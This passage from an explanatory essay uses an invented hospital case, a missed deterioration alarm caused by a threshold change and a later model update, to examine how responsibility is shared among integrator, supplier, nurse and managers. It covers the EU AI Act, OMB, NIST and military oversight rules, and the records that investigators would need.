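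A hospital can test these terms before it needs them. Once a year, the integrator could export everything the contract entitles her to and ask a colleague who has never worked on the alarm to set it up with another model on a test computer. If the thresholds exist only in the supplier's software, or the one person who understood the prompts has left, the hospital still has time to document what is missing.

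## Who is answerable at each stage?

A good contract settles what the supplier owes the hospital, but not who must explain to a family why no alarm came. Suppose nurses in the invented hospital complain in January about false alarms, and the integrator raises the alarm threshold from a score of 10% to 13%. In March the supplier installs a new version of the model, which gives lower scores to patients with heart failure. One night in April, a woman with heart failure tells her nurse that she feels breathless. The screen shows 11% and no alarm has sounded, so the nurse doesn't call a doctor, and the woman dies the next morning.

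The old model would have given her a score of 15%, so only one combination of model and threshold fails her:

| | Old model (15%) | New model (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10% | Alarm | Alarm |
| Threshold of 13% | Alarm | No alarm |

According to Müller and colleagues, the usual explanations are "design faults" and "user error". Investigators who look only for these may never ask who chose 13%. A threshold of 10% implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while 13% implies that it is only 6.7 times as bad. By changing the threshold, the integrator therefore changed a judgement that belonged to clinicians and management, perhaps without realising it.

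### Nobody responsible, or too many people?

None of these people meant any harm or foresaw this combination. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when AI causes harm for which no one is morally responsible, because no one had enough control over the system or could foresee what it would do. Blaming the model doesn't help because, as an article on AIhub points out, calling a failure "autonomous behavior" seems to explain it without identifying anyone responsible.

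*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, by Sienknecht, proposes an AI oversight body for decisions on going to war. The body would create the conditions for assigning individuals proxy responsibility, which means taking responsibility for the decisions of a person or machine that can't bear it. Erskine's report to the United Nations, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, also includes the proposal and describes the body as a state department that advises leaders. Its members would include developers, integrators and decision-makers, as well as experts in law, ethics and civil society.

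One objection is that there is no gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), discusses a lorry driver who takes every care and still kills a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but he would wrong the family if he said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people owe an answer if they helped to cause a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. By this test, the integrator, the supplier's engineers and the nurse all owe the woman's family an explanation. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) similarly argues that the gap comes down to older problems, such as how to divide responsibility when many people contribute to one result.

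If Kiener is right, the difficulty is that too many people are answerable. The family can't question all of them, and picking one would be arbitrary. He proposes that someone can volunteer to take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable without singling anyone out unfairly.

This also answers the objection to proxy responsibility, because it is useful to know in advance who will answer even if there is no gap in responsibility. But accepting responsibility doesn't give a proxy control. An oversight body that can only advise could be blamed for the decisions of a minister who ignored it. Erskine insists in the report that advice from AI doesn't reduce the responsibility of political and military leaders. A proxy should therefore have the authority to stop the system, and the leaders should remain answerable for their own decisions. Sienknecht's case for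 the body is theoretical, and there is no evidence yet of how well one would work.

### Who is the provider?

The EU's AI Act assigns legal duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes providers as developers and deployers as users, neither of which obviously covers integrators. The hospital is the deployer and the integrator works for it, so her decisions legally count as the hospital's. If the hospital had built the model itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

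Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that didn't build a system can still become its provider. This happens in three situations:

| What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | The hospital sells the supplier's alarm to other hospitals as its own |
| Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system | Its staff retrain the model on local records in a way the supplier never assessed |
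| Gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk | It uses a general language model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first |

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. If the supplier had assessed thresholds from 8% to 15%, the hospital would still be a deployer after the change to 13%. If the supplier had assessed only 10%, and the higher threshold reduced sensitivity below the level the Act required for this use, the hospital could become the provider of the altered system.

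The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system, though it must normally cooperate and share the necessary information. It is hard to say how this would work in the April case, where the supplier changed the model again after the hospital had changed the threshold. The contract should specify who assesses the two changes together.

### Duties from design to incident report

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Shortened, and arranged by stage, they are:

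| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines the intended purpose; manages risks throughout the system's life | Uses the system as the instructions require |
| Data and testing | Uses relevant and sufficiently representative data; states how accurate the system is | Checks that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Integration | Designs the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
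| Operation | Collects and analyses data on performance | Monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months |
| Suspected danger | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Suspends use and informs the provider and the authorities |
| Serious incident | Reports it to the authorities | Informs the provider at once, then the authorities |

Article 14 of the Act requires that, where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the deterioration alarm, this could be a switch that hides the scores. For software that helps run a power station, the provider first has to work out what a safe state is. The Act doesn't specify which nurse may use the switch or after how many false alarms, so the hospital still needs its own stop criteria.

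Under Article 26, deployers must suspend a system when they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights to an unacceptable degree, even if they have no proof of a fault. In the April case, a report from one ward that heart failure patients were getting oddly low scores might have been enough.

Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. For medical devices, the Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious harm. The hospital should therefore find out now which authority would expect a report about the alarm.

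Most of these duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027. For systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The deterioration alarm would probably count as a medical device, so the family of a patient who died in April 2027 would have to rely on device law, medical negligence law and similar rules.

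### Which rules bind, and which advise?

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier that sells the same alarm to army hospitals and civilian ones must still comply, but a government's intelligence summaries fall outside the Act. Other rules cover some of what it leaves out:

| Rule | Force | Whom it covers | What it requires or recommends on control |
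|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines | Civilian providers and deployers | A means of stopping high-risk systems; suspension when they may be dangerous |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Binding instruction | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | A fail-safe where practicable; an end to use that doesn't comply |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Any organisation | Clear responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system |
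| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Treaty | States that have joined it | A legal review of new weapons, with no specific duty to provide an off switch |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the department | The US military | Human judgement over the use of force; clear procedures for deactivation |
| NATO's principle of governability | Political commitment | NATO members | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |

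An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that tools for assessing patients' risks are high-impact. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, and training for users. If a use doesn't meet them, the agency must safely discontinue it unless a senior official grants a waiver. These rules would apply to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to a private hospital. The memo replaced one that was a year old, so agencies can't count on the rules staying the same for the life of a system.

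NIST, the American standards institute, recommends in its 2023 framework that organisations assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating systems whose results don't fit their intended use, and that they plan how to retire systems safely. A private hospital can ignore this advice or make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

### Weapons rules and advice on war

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. It plainly covers a new missile. Müller and colleagues suggest that it should also cover AI that advises on going to war, but states and lawyers may read it more narrowly. They add that a review can't be conclusive if nobody can determine in advance what the system will do. A review also covers only the version that lawyers examined,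 so a state needs a rule for deciding which updates require another. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, although its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

Directive 3000.09 has a similar limit. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers autonomy in weapon systems, so it doesn't clearly apply to a separate program that ranks targets or summarises intelligence. It also doesn't set a minimum time for the judgement. An officer with 14 minutes per target might satisfy the wording without having time for a proper check.

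NATO's principle is broader because it covers AI applications in general, but it doesn't specify who may deactivate a system or what should replace it. The proposals in Erskine's report include rules that state who is accountable when something goes wrong. The report also suggests contracts that let defence departments see a system's data, training process and limitations. After errors, it suggests reviews modelled on those for civilian casualties.

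Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that an audit trail supplies the evidence for holding a commander to account and doesn't excuse him. That evidence is useful only if someone independent can read it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state could keep every record international law might require and show none to its parliament or public. If the Pentagon never releases its report on the school in Minab, for example, outsiders will keep relying on leaks to learn who failed to update the target database.

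### What the records would have to show

The hospital is in a better position, because its own staff can decide now what to record. For the woman who died in April, investigators would need at least these records:

| Record | What it has to show | Whose conduct it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold change | Old and new values, date, reason, who agreed, and which model version the integrator tested | Integrator and managers |
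| Supplier's notice | What changed, for which patients, and when the supplier told the hospital | Supplier |
| Acceptance test | Whether anyone tried the new model with the 13% threshold, and on which patients | Integrator and supplier |
| Score log | Readings, model version, threshold and score that night, and whether the system sent an alarm | Integrator and supplier |
| Ward record | What the nurse saw and did, and how many other patients needed her | Nurse and managers |
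| Training record | Whether she had practised on missed cases and knew she could call a doctor despite a low score | Managers |
| Monitoring report | How the number of alarms changed, and who read the figures | The named doctor |

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) offers a longer checklist of such tasks, developed with companies and tested at a large Finnish financial firm. The checklist separates version control for the algorithm from version control for the whole system. A log that recorded only the model's version would include the supplier's change in March but not the integrator's in January.

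Suppose the records show that the integrator tested the 13% threshold on the old model, and that clinicians and managers agreed to it in writing. Her decision in January was then reasonable, and the main question is why nobody repeated the test in March. The supplier knew that some scores would fall and the hospital knew its threshold, but each may have lacked the other's information. Investigators should therefore check whether the supplier told the hospital about the lower scores and whether the hospital told the supplier its threshold. If the supplier warned the hospital about heart failure patients and the integrator installed the update anyway, most of the fault lies with the hospital. If the supplier announced only "improved performance", it has more to answer for, although the hospital could still have tested the update.

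The monitoring report may show that people had a chance to notice a problem. Suppose alarms fell from 26 a week to 20 after January and to 14 after March. Getting 56 alarms in four weeks instead of the expected 80 would be very unlikely by chance. But the nurses had asked for fewer alarms, so the doctor who read the figures may have seen the second fall as a further improvement.

The nurse is the easiest person to blame, because she was the last to see the patient. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses at Duke, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The AI Act places its duties on organisations, so the hospital would have to show it gave her the training and authority to disagree with a score. Her own professional duties come from other rules. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*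 (2019) finds that people who work with systems far more capable than themselves almost inevitably have only limited causal responsibility for the outcome.

That finding doesn't fully excuse her. The patient had told her about feeling breathless, and the model probably lacked that information. If she had time to examine the patient and knew that she could call a doctor whatever the score, she should have done more. If she was covering two wards and her manager had criticised her for unnecessary calls, the manager has to answer for that.

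To check how much each change mattered, investigators would run that night's readings through both models and apply both thresholds. They can do this only if the hospital or the supplier still has the old version and the readings as they stood at the time. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this, so the hospital should keep these records for at least as long as a patient or family can bring a claim.

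The hospital's specification should name an owner who has agreed to answer for the system, and she should meet the family within days rather than wait for the result. She can tell them that the system gave no alarm, that the hospital and the supplier had both changed it since January, and when they will hear more. She may turn out to have done nothing wrong, but by agreeing to the role she accepted that the family may come to her first.
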